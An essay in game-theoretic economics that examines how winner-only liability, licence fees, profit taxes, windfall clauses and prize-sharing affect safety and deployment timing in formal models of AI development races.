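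They consider consolidation, regulation of resources, commitment devices and a cautious public project, each of which can improve welfare in some circumstances. None of these policies charges the winner for harm. Commitment devices come closest to liability, because they too can move a firm's resources from speed to safety. In this model, a firm that credibly commits to going more slowly and safely should lead its rivals to slow down too. Gan found that rivals' reactions depend on the prize. With three companies, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too only if the prize is more than three times what each company keeps whether it wins or loses. Liability doesn't depend on one firm slowing down first, because it applies to whichever firm wins.

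Doom gives developers a reason to be careful, but it hurts all of them, whichever one causes it. Jensen and colleagues include a similar case, in which only the winner can cause a disaster but it harms every developer. Suppose harm from the winner's system cost each of the four developers $50 billion and left the prize intact. With unlimited budgets and safety bought before winning, each would spend $1.6 billion on safety, the same as under liability, because a developer's safety spending affects the risk only if it wins. The risk would again be 8%. But effort would stay at $18.75 billion, because losing to an equally careful rival would leave a developer just as exposed to the harm.

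Under winner-only liability, a developer that stays out of the race owes nothing, so it would have no reason to compete for a prize smaller than the damages and safety costs that come with it. Firms facing doom, by contrast, may keep racing even then.

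## Liability in the "Racing to the precipice" model

Developers in a Tullock contest spend money on both speed and safety. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) has no budgets or spending. Each developer has a fixed ability to build AI and chooses only how careful to be, and being more careful makes it slower.

### The race without liability

Each of n developers has a random capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The developer with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level, so the losers' safety has no effect on the outcome.

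A developer gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 1 − e if a rival's does, where e is enmity. Everyone gets 0 after a disaster. Enmity ranges from 0, where a rival's success is as good for the developer as its own, to 1, where it is as bad as a disaster.

The size of µ determines how much a developer can gain by being careless. When µ is 1, the weakest possible developer can catch up with the strongest by dropping every precaution. When µ is 10, doing so closes only a tenth of the gap between them.

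In equilibrium, developers' safety levels depend on what they know. In the no-information condition, no developer knows any capability, even its own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when AI researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. All developers then choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A developer that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth es, because the AI works with probability s and success is worth e more to the winner than to a loser. But the developer would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut adds ε to its risk of disaster. The gain and loss balance when s = µ/(en). With e and µ both equal to 1, two developers choose a safety level of 0.5 and five choose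 0.2.

With private information, each developer knows only its own capability, x, and chooses the safety level s = x/(en − e + 1). Weak developers take the largest risks, so a disaster is most likely when every developer happens to be weak.

With public information, every developer knows the others' capabilities. The most capable developer always wins, and its safety level is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up and e is enmity. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The runner-up could win only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, which would give it an average payoff of just under 0.2. If it lets the leader win, its average payoff is half of 0.4, or 0.2, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the runner-up would do better by overtaking.

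In all three conditions, more enmity increases the danger. Adding developers usually does too, but it reduces the danger when information is private and µ is high, because a weak developer is less likely to win against more rivals. The no-information condition is always the safest. In the journal version, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) made the model's policy lessons conditional on the results persisting in more realistic models.

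### A charge for causing a disaster

Suppose the winner has to pay damages of L, in units where a success is worth 1, if its AI causes a disaster. If a success is worth $100 billion and damages are $50 billion, L is 0.5. The winner's average payoff falls from s to s − (1 − s)L, and a loser's payoff stays the same. The formulas with L below are new, derived from the published payoffs.

Liability changes both sides of the no-information calculation. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is now worth only es − (1 − s)L. A developer that would have won anyway has more to lose by cutting safety, because it risks the damages as well as the success, a total of 1 + L. The two sides balance when (es − (1 − s)L)/µ = (1 + L)/n. Solving for s gives the formula in the first row of the table. Each formula is capped at 1.

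| What each developer knows | Safety without liability | Safety with liability |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | L/(e + L) + µ(1 + L)/(n(e + L)) |
| Its own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) | L/(e + L) + (1 + L)x/((n − 1)(e + L) + 1 + L) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e for the leader | L/(e + L) + Δ(1 + L)/(e + L) for the leader |

With public information, the runner-up's choice again determines the leader's safety. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must lower its own safety to s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of (1 + L)(s − Δ) − L. Its expected payoff from losing is (1 − e)s. Setting the two payoffs equal gives the formula in the last row.

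All three formulas begin with the same term, L/(e + L), which sets a minimum safety level. A developer that won with a safety level below this minimum would do worse, on average, than if an equally careful rival had won, because the damages it risked would outweigh the advantage of winning. With e = 1 and L = 1, the minimum is one-half.

Above the floor, developers race as in the original model, but with enmity raised from e to (e + L)/(1 + L). If safety is measured from the floor upwards, the payoffs otherwise differ from the original ones only by a constant and a common multiplier, which don't affect anyone's choice. Putting the higher enmity into the original formulas and adding the floor gives the right-hand column of the table.

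At e = 1 the higher enmity is still 1, so liability adds L/(1 + L) to everyone's safety. At lower enmity, liability makes developers compete somewhat harder above the floor, but the floor adds more safety than this competition removes. For five developers with no information, e = 0.5 and µ = 1, safety is 0.4 without liability. With L = 1 it rises to 0.93, of which the floor is 0.67 and the part above it is 0.27. Liability raises safety in all three information conditions unless safety is already complete.

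The floor matters most in the races that would otherwise be the most dangerous. If everyone knows that two leaders are equally capable, their safety in the original model is 0, because Δ is 0. With e = 1, liability of L = 1 raises it to 0.5. The number of developers doesn't affect the floor. A race between a hundred developers with no information and e = µ = 1 has a safety level of 0.01 without liability and 0.51 with L = 1. In the Tullock contest, by contrast, developers that had to buy safety before winning bought less of it when they had more rivals.

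### Why racers can gain from being liable

Suppose a fifth developer, Fir, joins Aspen, Birch, Cedar and Elm, with e = 1 and µ = 1. The table gives the risk of disaster in each information condition, averaged over the possible capabilities, and what each developer can expect to earn when it has no information.

| Damages (L) | Safety, no information | Risk, no information | Risk, private information | Risk, public information | Each developer's expected payoff, no information |
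|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 80% | 83% | 83% | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 47% | 50% | 50% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 30% | 33% | 34% | 0.08 |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 3% | 8% | 0.20 |

Setting damages equal to the value of a success (L = 1) doubles each developer's expected payoff. The winner's AI succeeds 70% of the time, compared with 20% without liability. After 0.3 in expected damages, the winner's expected payoff is 0.4, compared with 0.2 without liability. Each developer wins one time in five in both cases, so its expected payoff rises from 0.04 to 0.08.

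The developers gain from liability because their cuts in safety offset each other. If all five cut safety by the same amount, each still has a one-in-five chance of winning, but the AI is more likely to fail. They would all prefer that everyone be more careful, but without liability each would be tempted to undercut the others. Liability reduces that temptation for all of them at once by making undercutting more expensive.

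Each developer benefits only because the others also raise their safety. If the other four kept their safety at 0.2 when L rose to 1, Aspen's best reply would be a safety level of about 0.62. It would seldom win, and its expected payoff would fall from 0.04 to about 0.003.

With no information, each developer's expected payoff is µ(1 + L)/n² + (1 − e)s, which rises with L until safety is complete at L = en/µ − 1, or 4 in this example. Raising damages further has no effect, because no disaster occurs and nobody pays. Damages this high deter developers only if they believe that the winner could and would pay four times the value of a success after a disaster that had destroyed its business.

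In the Tullock contest with a fixed risk, liability left developers worse off, because the money they saved by wasting less on effort only partly made up for the damages. In the precipice model, racing lowers developers' own chance of a working AI. Liability at L = 1 leaves them better off because it restores some of that chance, and this gain is worth more than the damages they expect to pay.

### Licence fees and profit taxes

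This race also becomes safer if the winner pays a fixed charge, T, whether or not there is a disaster. The charge makes winning less attractive without changing how bad a disaster would be. It adds T/e to safety in all three information conditions, so with no information, safety becomes µ/(en) + T/e.

A licence fee gave developers no reason to reduce risk when they could pay for safety separately. In "Racing to the precipice", a developer that cares less about winning can only respond by being more careful, because it has no spending to cut. If developers could also save money by buying fewer chips, the fee would partly reduce their spending and would improve safety less.

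Even here the fee costs developers more than liability does. A fee of 0.5 and damages of 1 both raise the five developers' safety to 0.7, but the winner always pays the full 0.5 fee, while it expects to pay only 0.3 in damages. Each developer's expected payoff stays at 0.04 under the fee, because the value of the extra chance of success exactly offsets the fee. One practical advantage of the fee is that a government can collect it before anything goes wrong.

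A proportional charge takes a share k of a successful winner's payoff and nothing after a disaster. If the losers' payoffs stay the same, no-information safety becomes µ(1 − k)/(n(e − k)), as long as k is less than e. At e = 1 the brackets cancel and safety doesn't change, because the charge reduces the value of winning and what the winner would lose in a disaster by the same proportion. With a 25% charge, the five developers stay at a safety level of 0.2, and each expects to earn 0.03 instead of 0.04.

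At lower enmity, the tax does improve safety. It doesn't reduce a loser's payoff of 1 − e, so it takes a larger proportion of the gap between winning and losing than of the winner's payoff. With e = 0.5, a 25% tax halves that gap and raises the five developers' safety from 0.4 to 0.6. Such a tax is at least under discussion in the United States, where *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) includes a windfall profits tax.

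### Giving the winnings away

The effect of a proportional charge also depends on who gets the money. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed that AI companies commit in advance to donating a large part of any extremely large profits for the benefit of humanity. They were concerned more with fairness than safety, and wanted to cushion people against job losses and inequality. Under their provisional scale, a company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of the world's annual output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1% of output, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that.

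Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added such a pledge to the precipice model. The winner gives away a share τ of its prize if its AI succeeds. Developers may value the donations less than their own money, so the model includes a "donation enmity", d, which works like ordinary enmity. At d = 0 a developer values the donations as much as keeping the prize, and at d = 1 it values them no more than a disaster.

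The winner then gets (1 − τ) + τ(1 − d) from a success, and a loser gets (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d). Both benefit equally from the donations. Bova and his colleagues rewrite these payoffs using two factors. The first, 1 − τd, multiplies both the winner's and the losers' payoffs, so it lowers everyone's payoff but does not affect their decisions about safety. The second, (1 − τ)/(1 − τd), multiplies enmity. It is below 1 whenever developers see any value in the donations, so the pledge has the same effect on safety as making the developers less hostile to one another.

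If the five developers with e = 1 pledge half the prize and d is 0.4, their effective enmity falls to 0.625 and, with no information, their safety rises from 0.2 to 0.32. (This and the other five-developer examples below are new calculations.) At e = 1, a tax that left the losers' payoffs unchanged would have had no effect, whereas the clause works because losers still value what the winner gives away.

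Liability and the clause therefore affect different parts of the model. The clause lowers enmity but sets no minimum level of safety. Two leaders who are known to be equally capable still take no precautions under any pledge short of the whole prize, because the leader's safety is proportional to its lead. The winner also donates under the clause after a success, whereas it owes damages under liability after a disaster.

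#### When developers would sign

A developer might hope to benefit from its rivals' pledges without making one. Bova and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. Each developer then compares a race in which all have signed with one in which none has.

If developers sign before they know anyone's capability and pledge the whole prize, effective enmity falls to zero, the winner is completely safe, so the AI is certain to work, and everyone gets 1 − d. Signing is worthwhile if this is more than a developer expects from the ordinary race. In the paper's main example, with two developers, µ = 2, e = 0.5 and public information once the race begins, developers gain from signing if donation enmity is at most about 0.4.

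Developers are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous, because they have less to lose. With e = µ = 1 and public information, the five developers each expect a payoff of only about 0.033 from the race, so they would pledge the whole prize even to causes they considered 96% as bad as a disaster.

Developers may also sign once they know who is ahead. The leader is then the hardest to persuade. If it is already completely safe, a pledge can only lower its payoff. If its safety would otherwise be 0.5 and d is 0.4, a pledge of 62.5% is just enough to make it completely safe, and its average payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If the leader isn't already completely safe and d is at most 0.5, some pledge benefits everyone. Bova and colleagues conclude that developers that signed early would seldom want to leave later, although the leader might want to renegotiate a smaller pledge.

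That conclusion concerns what developers want before they know whether the AI works. After a success, the winner would be better off keeping the money. O'Keefe and colleagues worried about loopholes and creative accounting and, as Bova and colleagues report, about a winner becoming powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. Larks (2023), in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, argued that the clause would mainly benefit the companies' managers and could make the race worse. In the model, a manager who expected to control the donations would value them much more after winning than after losing, so the donations would no longer narrow the gap.

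The pledges in the model are also far larger than those in the original proposal. O'Keefe and colleagues calculate that a company earning $5 trillion in a year when world output was $268 trillion would owe about $488 billion, or just under 10% of its profits. A pledge of that size would raise the five developers' safety from 0.20 to 0.21 if d were 0.4. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) report in *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* that Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund in October 2026 and that OpenAI was exploring ways to share profits. Such pledges may benefit the public, but they are too small to slow a race much in this model.

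Larger reductions in the gap between winning and losing could lower the risk substantially. Gan separates the contest for the prize from companies' tendency to ignore the risk they impose on one another. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, removing only the contest closes more than 90% of the difference in risk between racing companies and companies under a common speed rule. If the chance is 25%, it closes 69%. Removing the contest closes less of the difference if companies have already stopped ignoring the risk to one another. Averaged over the two orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65% of the difference in the first scenario and 44% in the second. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models deployment timing, likewise finds that either enough liability or enough prize-sharing would stop firms from rushing.

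### When a disaster costs some developers more than others

The precipice model gives every developer a payoff of 0 after a disaster. Bova and colleagues point out that the disaster need not kill anyone, since an accident that led to a complete ban on the technology would also leave all developers with nothing. Courts award damages for many harms that would not have this effect. For example, a winner whose system injures thousands of people may keep its business and its lead.

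Suppose the harm falls on outsiders and the prize survives. The winner gets 1 − (1 − s)L on average, and each loser gets 1 − e. With no information, safety is 1 − e/L + µ/n, or zero if that is negative. This considerably changes the results for the five developers with e = µ = 1.

| Damages (L) | Safety if harm destroys the prize | Expected payoff | Safety if the prize survives | Expected payoff |
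|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |

If the winner keeps the prize even when its AI causes harm, developers take no precautions unless damages exceed five-sixths of the prize. Smaller awards cost them money without making them any safer. Developers never gain from liability in this case, because without it the harm costs them nothing. The claim that liability benefits racers therefore applies only to harms that would also destroy the winner's prize.

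A disaster could also be worse for developers than getting nothing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states racing to build superintelligence, where losing control of it can harm both more than winning could benefit either. In the precipice model, an extra loss C to every developer from a disaster has the same effect as dividing enmity by 1 + C. If C is 1, the five developers' safety rises from 0.2 to 0.4. If only the winner bears that loss, as damages, safety rises to 0.7.

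The shared cost of a disaster encourages less caution than a charge on the winner because it doesn't create a minimum level of precaution. A developer suffers this cost whether it or a rival causes the disaster, so the cost gives it no reason to let an equally careful rival win. If the two leading developers were equally capable and information were public, they would take no precautions, however terrible the disaster. A penalty on every entrant after a disaster would have the same weakness.

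Roussel and colleagues reach a less bleak conclusion about shared costs, partly because their states can't undercut each other by small amounts. Each state either pauses, which removes the risk, or races with a 15% risk of disaster. If the cost of losing control is high enough, both states are better off pausing, even if each cares only about itself. The danger is greatest when they are equally capable, because racing then has the most effect on who wins.

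Adding liability to the model's payoffs shows how much it matters who bears the loss. In a winner-takes-all race between two equally capable states, with little luck involved (σ = 0.1), one state would pause while the other kept racing only if both stood to lose at least 8.9 times the value of a safe win from a loss of control. If a disaster took nothing from the states but the prize, damages of 3.2 times the value of a safe win, payable only by the winner, would be enough. A court could not easily collect damages from a superpower, but the same calculation applies to two companies.

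A disaster may ruin the winner, Birch, but leave its rivals free to sell their own systems. Each rival then gets a payoff b, and safety cannot fall below b/(e + b) even without liability. With b = 0.5, the five developers choose a safety level of 0.47 instead of 0.2. A regulator that closed only the responsible company would therefore do more for safety in this model than one that banned the technology for everyone.

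### Larger deviations, luck and unequal stakes

The published formulas come from first-order conditions, which show that a developer can't gain from a small change in safety but don't rule out gains from a large one. With no information, no developer can gain from a large change either. At L = 1 and safety of 0.7, each of the five developers expects a payoff of 0.08. If one of them cut its safety to 0.6, its chance of winning would rise from 20% to 30%, but its expected payoff would fall to 0.06. If it raised its safety to 0.8, its chance of winning would fall to about 12% and its expected payoff to 0.07. An algebraic check gives the same result for any number of developers and any level of enmity, and for private information too.

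Public information is more troublesome, because the runner-up expects to lose and so has nothing to lose by bluffing. It can choose a safety level so low that it would regret winning, which forces the leader to take more risk to stay ahead. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, any safety level between 0.2 and 0.4 for the leader is an equilibrium without liability, and Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives the highest. With L = 1, the range is 0.6 to 0.93. Bluffing can therefore push the leader slightly below the floor of 0.67, but every equilibrium with liability is still safer than any without it.

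Bluffing becomes risky if the runner-up can win by luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck to a two-player version of the model, so that a higher score improves the chance of winning without guaranteeing it. They proved that the public-information race then has only one equilibrium in which neither player randomises. As luck becomes less important, the leader's safety in that equilibrium approaches Δ/e. The race with liability becomes the same problem when safety is measured from the floor, so a little luck also selects the liability formula for public information.

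Luck usually makes the race safer, because cutting corners on safety gives less of an advantage. Luck also weakens the original warning that public information makes the race more dangerous. In one of Emery-Xu and colleagues' examples, public information is more dangerous than private information only when a small lead is very likely to decide the race.

The model's developers may differ in capability, but they all have the same enmity and face the same damages. Emery-Xu and colleagues let states differ in how much they mind a disaster. In their model, when states mind a disaster more on average, safety rises or stays the same. But a cautious state takes more risks against a reckless rival than against another cautious one.

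Unequal exposure to damages could have a similar effect. With public information, the leader's safety depends on how far the runner-up is willing to cut its own, which depends on what the runner-up would have to pay if it won and caused a disaster. If the runner-up has no assets to lose, the leader's own liability does not make the leader more careful, even if the leader is wealthy.

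## Liability and the timing of deployment

A developer can also make its system safer by delaying its release. Six more months of testing may reveal a dangerous fault, but a rival may release its own system first. Economists study such decisions with preemption games, in which each player chooses when to act and the first to act gets most of the reward. Winner-only liability makes going first more expensive, so it ought to delay deployment.

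### Why a shared catastrophe cancels out

In December 2025 Tan published a preemption game about AGI, which he revised in May 2026. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, restates its payoffs and builds on them. Two developers, say Birch and Cedar, can each release an AGI system at any time. Whichever releases first is the leader, and the other becomes the follower. The leader pays a cost c. With probability s its system is safe and worth V, and the follower gets a share f of that value. If the system is unsafe, a catastrophe costs each developer C. Their average payoffs are:

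- Leader: (1 − f)sV − (1 − s)C − c
- Follower: fsV − (1 − s)C

The expected cost of a catastrophe, (1 − s)C, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a developer compares leading with following.

Suppose release costs $10 billion (c), the system has an 80% chance of being safe (s), a catastrophe would cost each developer $100 billion (C), and the follower gets nothing. Leading is better than following once V exceeds the preemption threshold of c/s, or $12.5 billion. The leader expects to make money only if V exceeds the survival threshold of (c + (1 − s)C)/s, or $37.5 billion. A planner who counted both developers' losses would wait until V reached the social threshold of (c + 2(1 − s)C)/s, or $62.5 billion. The dollar figures for Birch and Cedar are new calculations from Tan's formulas.

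Tan calls the range between the preemption and survival thresholds the "suicide region". If V is $20 billion, the leader expects to lose $14 billion and the follower $20 billion. Birch expects to lose less by leading, so it releases its system if it thinks Cedar is about to, even though neither would lose anything if both held back.

A worse catastrophe widens this region. If C doubles to $200 billion, the survival threshold rises to $62.5 billion and the social threshold to $112.5 billion, but the preemption threshold stays at $12.5 billion.

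An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, applies the argument to Washington and Beijing and contrasts their AI race with nuclear deterrence. In Tan's version of a nuclear standoff, a side that doesn't strike avoids the war, whereas holding back in the AI race gives no such protection. The cost of a nuclear war therefore counts only against striking. With the same numbers, neither side would strike for a gain of less than $37.5 billion, and that threshold would rise with the cost of the war.

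### Charging the leader alone

Liability can restore the difference between leading and following. If the leader owes damages of L after a catastrophe, its average payoff falls by (1 − s)L and the follower's doesn't change. If the follower gets no share, the preemption threshold becomes (c + (1 − s)L)/s. This equals the social threshold when L = 2C, so the leader must owe twice what each developer loses, which Tan calls the double liability rule.

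Damages of $100 billion raise the preemption threshold from $12.5 billion to $37.5 billion, and damages of $200 billion raise it to $62.5 billion. If the chance of a safe system rises to 90%, with damages still at $200 billion, the social and preemption thresholds both fall to $33.3 billion.

The two in the rule is the number of developers. If Aspen and Elm were also in the race and stood to lose $100 billion each, the leader would have to owe $400 billion. Tan's planner also ignores everyone outside the race, and counting the public's losses would raise the required damages further.

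The double liability rule also assumes that the damages go to someone other than the two developers, such as the state. If the leader had to compensate the follower, ordinary damages of $100 billion would be enough. Birch would then bear $200 billion in losses, its own and Cedar's, if it led, and none if it followed, because Cedar would compensate it. The double liability rule produces the same $200 billion difference.

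### The leader still expects to lose money

Tan describes liability of 2C as eliminating the suicide region, but the leader's expected payoff is still negative at the new threshold, where V is $62.5 billion. The leader expects to gain $50 billion from a safe system, but it also expects $20 billion in its own losses from a catastrophe, $40 billion in damages and $10 billion in release costs, for a net loss of $20 billion. The follower also expects to lose $20 billion, so at that value both are indifferent between leading and following.

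Liability makes leading less profitable at every value of V, so the leader's break-even point also rises, from $37.5 billion to $87.5 billion. The range in which a developer would release at an expected loss is still $25 billion wide, but now runs from $62.5 billion to $87.5 billion. Liability does prevent deployment that leaves the two developers and whoever receives the damages worse off in total. At $62.5 billion, the bottom of that range, the expected damages of $40 billion exactly offset the developers' combined loss.

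Tan's proposal for collecting the money doesn't match this formula. No court could collect damages after a catastrophe that killed everyone, so Tan wants the leader to post collateral before release, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. The leader would forfeit the collateral for releasing a system without independent safety certification, whether or not a catastrophe followed. In the formula, the leader pays only if its system turns out to be unsafe.

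If an uncertified leader were certain to forfeit $200 billion, the preemption threshold would be $262.5 billion, more than four times the social threshold. A forfeit of $40 billion would be enough to delay uncertified release until V reached $62.5 billion. But because this charge is fixed, with a 90% chance of safety it would still delay uncertified release until V reached $55.6 billion, although the social threshold would be only $33.3 billion.

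A certified developer would forfeit nothing and would race again. If certification guaranteed a 95% chance of safety at no extra cost, the preemption threshold would be $10.5 billion, about half the social threshold of $21.1 billion. Certified systems would be much safer, but developers would still release them too early.

### Sharing the prize

Tan concedes that no company or government could post collateral of twice the cost of global ruin. He considers liability most useful for severe disasters that society would survive, and argues that smaller collateral would still delay release. Liability also leaves the winner with the whole prize, and a leader might accept losing its collateral in exchange for dominance. Tan therefore recommends also giving the follower a share of the prize, for instance through a windfall clause.

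If the follower receives a share f and there is no liability, the preemption threshold is c/(s(1 − 2f)). By Tan's formula, this equals the social threshold when f = (1 − s)C/(c + 2(1 − s)C), which is 40% for Birch and Cedar. A smaller share combined with smaller damages can produce the same delay.

| Policy | Preemption threshold | Each developer's expected payoff at that threshold |
|---|---|---|
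| None | $12.5 billion | −$20 billion |
| Damages of $100 billion | $37.5 billion | −$20 billion |
| Damages of $200 billion | $62.5 billion | −$20 billion |
| Damages of $100 billion, paid to the follower | $62.5 billion | $0 |
| 40% share for the follower | $62.5 billion | $0 |
| 20% share and damages of $100 billion | $62.5 billion | −$10 billion |

With a 40% share, the developers wait until they expect to break even. But the right share is hard to set, since a 30% share gives a threshold of $31.3 billion and a 45% share gives $125 billion. With equal shares, neither developer would ever want to lead, because the leader would pay the $10 billion release cost alone. Tan would accept too long a delay, arguing that society can recover from a late deployment but not from global ruin.

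These figures assume that the loser of the race only misses out on the gains from winning. The Lowy Institute article describes the loser as facing defeat and a loss of sovereignty. Suppose a safe system worth V to Birch would cost Cedar half of V. Cedar then has a stronger reason to go first, while society gains only half as much from the system. The preemption threshold falls to $8.3 billion and the social threshold rises to $125 billion. Damages would have to be $700 billion, instead of $200 billion, to close the gap.

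### Developers that distrust their rivals

A developer may also believe that its rival's system would be more dangerous than its own. Tan calls the resulting extra reason to go first the saviour premium. It equals C times the difference between the two systems' chances of being safe, as the developer sees them.

If Birch thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and Cedar's has a 70% chance, it expects to lose $20 billion from a catastrophe if it leads and $30 billion if it follows. The $10 billion difference covers the cost of release, so Birch would release first even if its system had no commercial value. If Cedar also gives its own system an 80% chance and Birch's a 70% chance, at least one of them is wrong, but both will hurry to release.

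A bigger catastrophe increases the saviour premium, so an accident that convinced both developers that AGI was more dangerous could make them release sooner, whereas greater danger usually delays release. Damages of $200 billion would raise Birch's threshold from zero to $50 billion, which is less than the $62.5 billion threshold the same damages produce when the developers trust each other's systems equally.

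### Who would impose the charge

Kapelko objects that Tan's remedies need an outside authority that can coerce the players, and no such authority exists for the whole world. The objection is strongest for a race between the United States and China, and weaker for one between two companies in the same country.

Kapelko proposes a voluntary matchmaker that would help developers share computing power, data and research findings. It would charge a fee for each deal and spend the money on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The fee would equal the extra expected damage caused by cooperation bringing AGI sooner. A developer that bypassed the matchmaker would lose access to future deals.

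The full fee might deter developers. If the remaining risk shrinks at the same percentage rate as the value of AGI grows, the fee would exceed Birch and Cedar's gain from a deal whenever V was below $20 billion. This range includes the lower part of the suicide region.

The scheme would also need to make AGI almost completely safe. Under Kapelko's correction of Tan's condition, the suicide region exists when (1 − s)C exceeds cf/(1 − 2f). If the follower gets a 10% share, the region would disappear only once the chance of a safe system reached 98.75%. If the follower gets nothing, the region remains as long as there is any risk.

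Kapelko acknowledges that some alignment research also makes AI more capable. If too much of the funded work has this effect, a larger fund can't make safety overtake capabilities. Government programmes could also ignore the matchmaker.

### When a rival might wait too

Tan's cancellation result assumes that if Birch holds back, Cedar will deploy an equally dangerous system anyway. That is plausible if the value of AGI keeps rising and each developer expects the other to deploy soon. But if Birch's restraint led Cedar to wait as well, Birch would avoid the catastrophe, and the cost of the catastrophe would no longer cancel out of the comparison between leading and following.

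In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that observe each other and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm developing at full speed. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can race at full speed or stay level with safety research.

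If the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint isn't. At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing are equilibria. If the risk is high, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing at full speed in every situation no longer is. A greater shared risk can therefore slow the race in this model, but not in Tan's.

Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety research moves half as fast as a racing firm. If the disaster rate is constant whenever firms are ahead of safety research, pacing becomes possible when that rate reaches 0.5, where the risk cancels out the extra profit growth from racing together. A firm loses more profit growth by slowing down if its rival keeps racing, so full-speed racing remains an equilibrium until the disaster rate exceeds 1.

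Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model lose only their own profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also took society's losses into account, as liability would encourage them to do. But pacing also requires firms to be able to see whether their rivals are pacing. At intermediate risk, pacing can break down if a firm can hide its progress for too long before deployment.

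### Separating the prize from the danger to others

Gan models three companies moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The companies share the risk of a catastrophe, and moving faster leaves less time for safety knowledge to accumulate. Both the prize and each company's disregard for the others' losses encourage speed.

Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the monthly risks. A total of 1.39 means a 75% chance of catastrophe. The "value of a month" is how much one more month of delay reduces this total. A company's racing hurdle is the smallest reduction for which it will accept that delay.

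If one company speeds up enough to finish a month earlier, getting its reward sooner raises its expected payoff by 0.25%. The head start also raises its chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points, which adds another 2.5%. But the company's own system accounts for only a third of the industry's hazard, so if it alone waits a month, the hazard falls by only a third as much as it would if every company waited. It therefore accepts the delay only if that smaller reduction is worth at least 2.75%, which means a month's delay by the whole industry must be worth at least 8.25%.

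Gan's general formula for the hurdle is nr + κ(n − 1)π. Here n is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize as a share of everything the companies have at stake.

| What determines the companies' speed | Hurdle per month | Computing power used for research | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
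| Ordinary racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each company counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets one speed for all | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

(The 37 months is a new calculation from Gan's formula for arrival dates; the other figures are Gan's.)

The second row shows roughly what ideal liability could achieve without reducing the prize. A company that had to compensate the other two for everything they lost would have to take into account the danger to all three. In Gan's model, however, a catastrophe would leave nobody with money to pay compensation.

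Ideal liability would also cover losses to the public, which Gan leaves out. If the public stood to lose ten times as much as the three companies combined, and each company counted that loss too, the hurdle would fall to 0.25%. This is the same as under the common rule, even though the companies would still be competing for the prize.

Voluntary measures do less in this model. If only one company adopts the speed set by the common rule, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, requires safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. Gan concludes that the accord leaves the racing hurdle unchanged.

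### Halving the prize

Winner-only liability can also reduce the prize itself, for instance if the winner expects to pay for harms smaller than a catastrophe. In Gan's main scenario the prize is three times what each company keeps whether it wins or loses. If expected liability took half of it, the racing hurdle would fall from 8.3% to about 5.8% a month. (Gan doesn't report this case; the figure comes from the formula.)

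The part of the hurdle that comes from the prize falls by a third, from 7.5% to 5%, although the prize has halved. A smaller prize gives a company less reason to hurry but also less to lose in a catastrophe. The other 0.75% doesn't depend on the prize.

Even so, research would slow considerably. Two of Gan's other cases have hurdles of 5% and 6.8%. With the 5% hurdle, companies put 11% of their computing power into research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With the 6.8% hurdle, those figures are 25% and 66%. Halving the prize should give results between the two cases. Research would then fall by at least half, as effort does in the Tullock contest, but the chance of catastrophe would stay above 50%. Cutting the prize by two-thirds would lower it only to 49%.

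Halving the prize would have a larger effect if companies also counted all the hazard they added. The hurdle would then be about 1.9%, and the chance of catastrophe would be between 12% and 33%.

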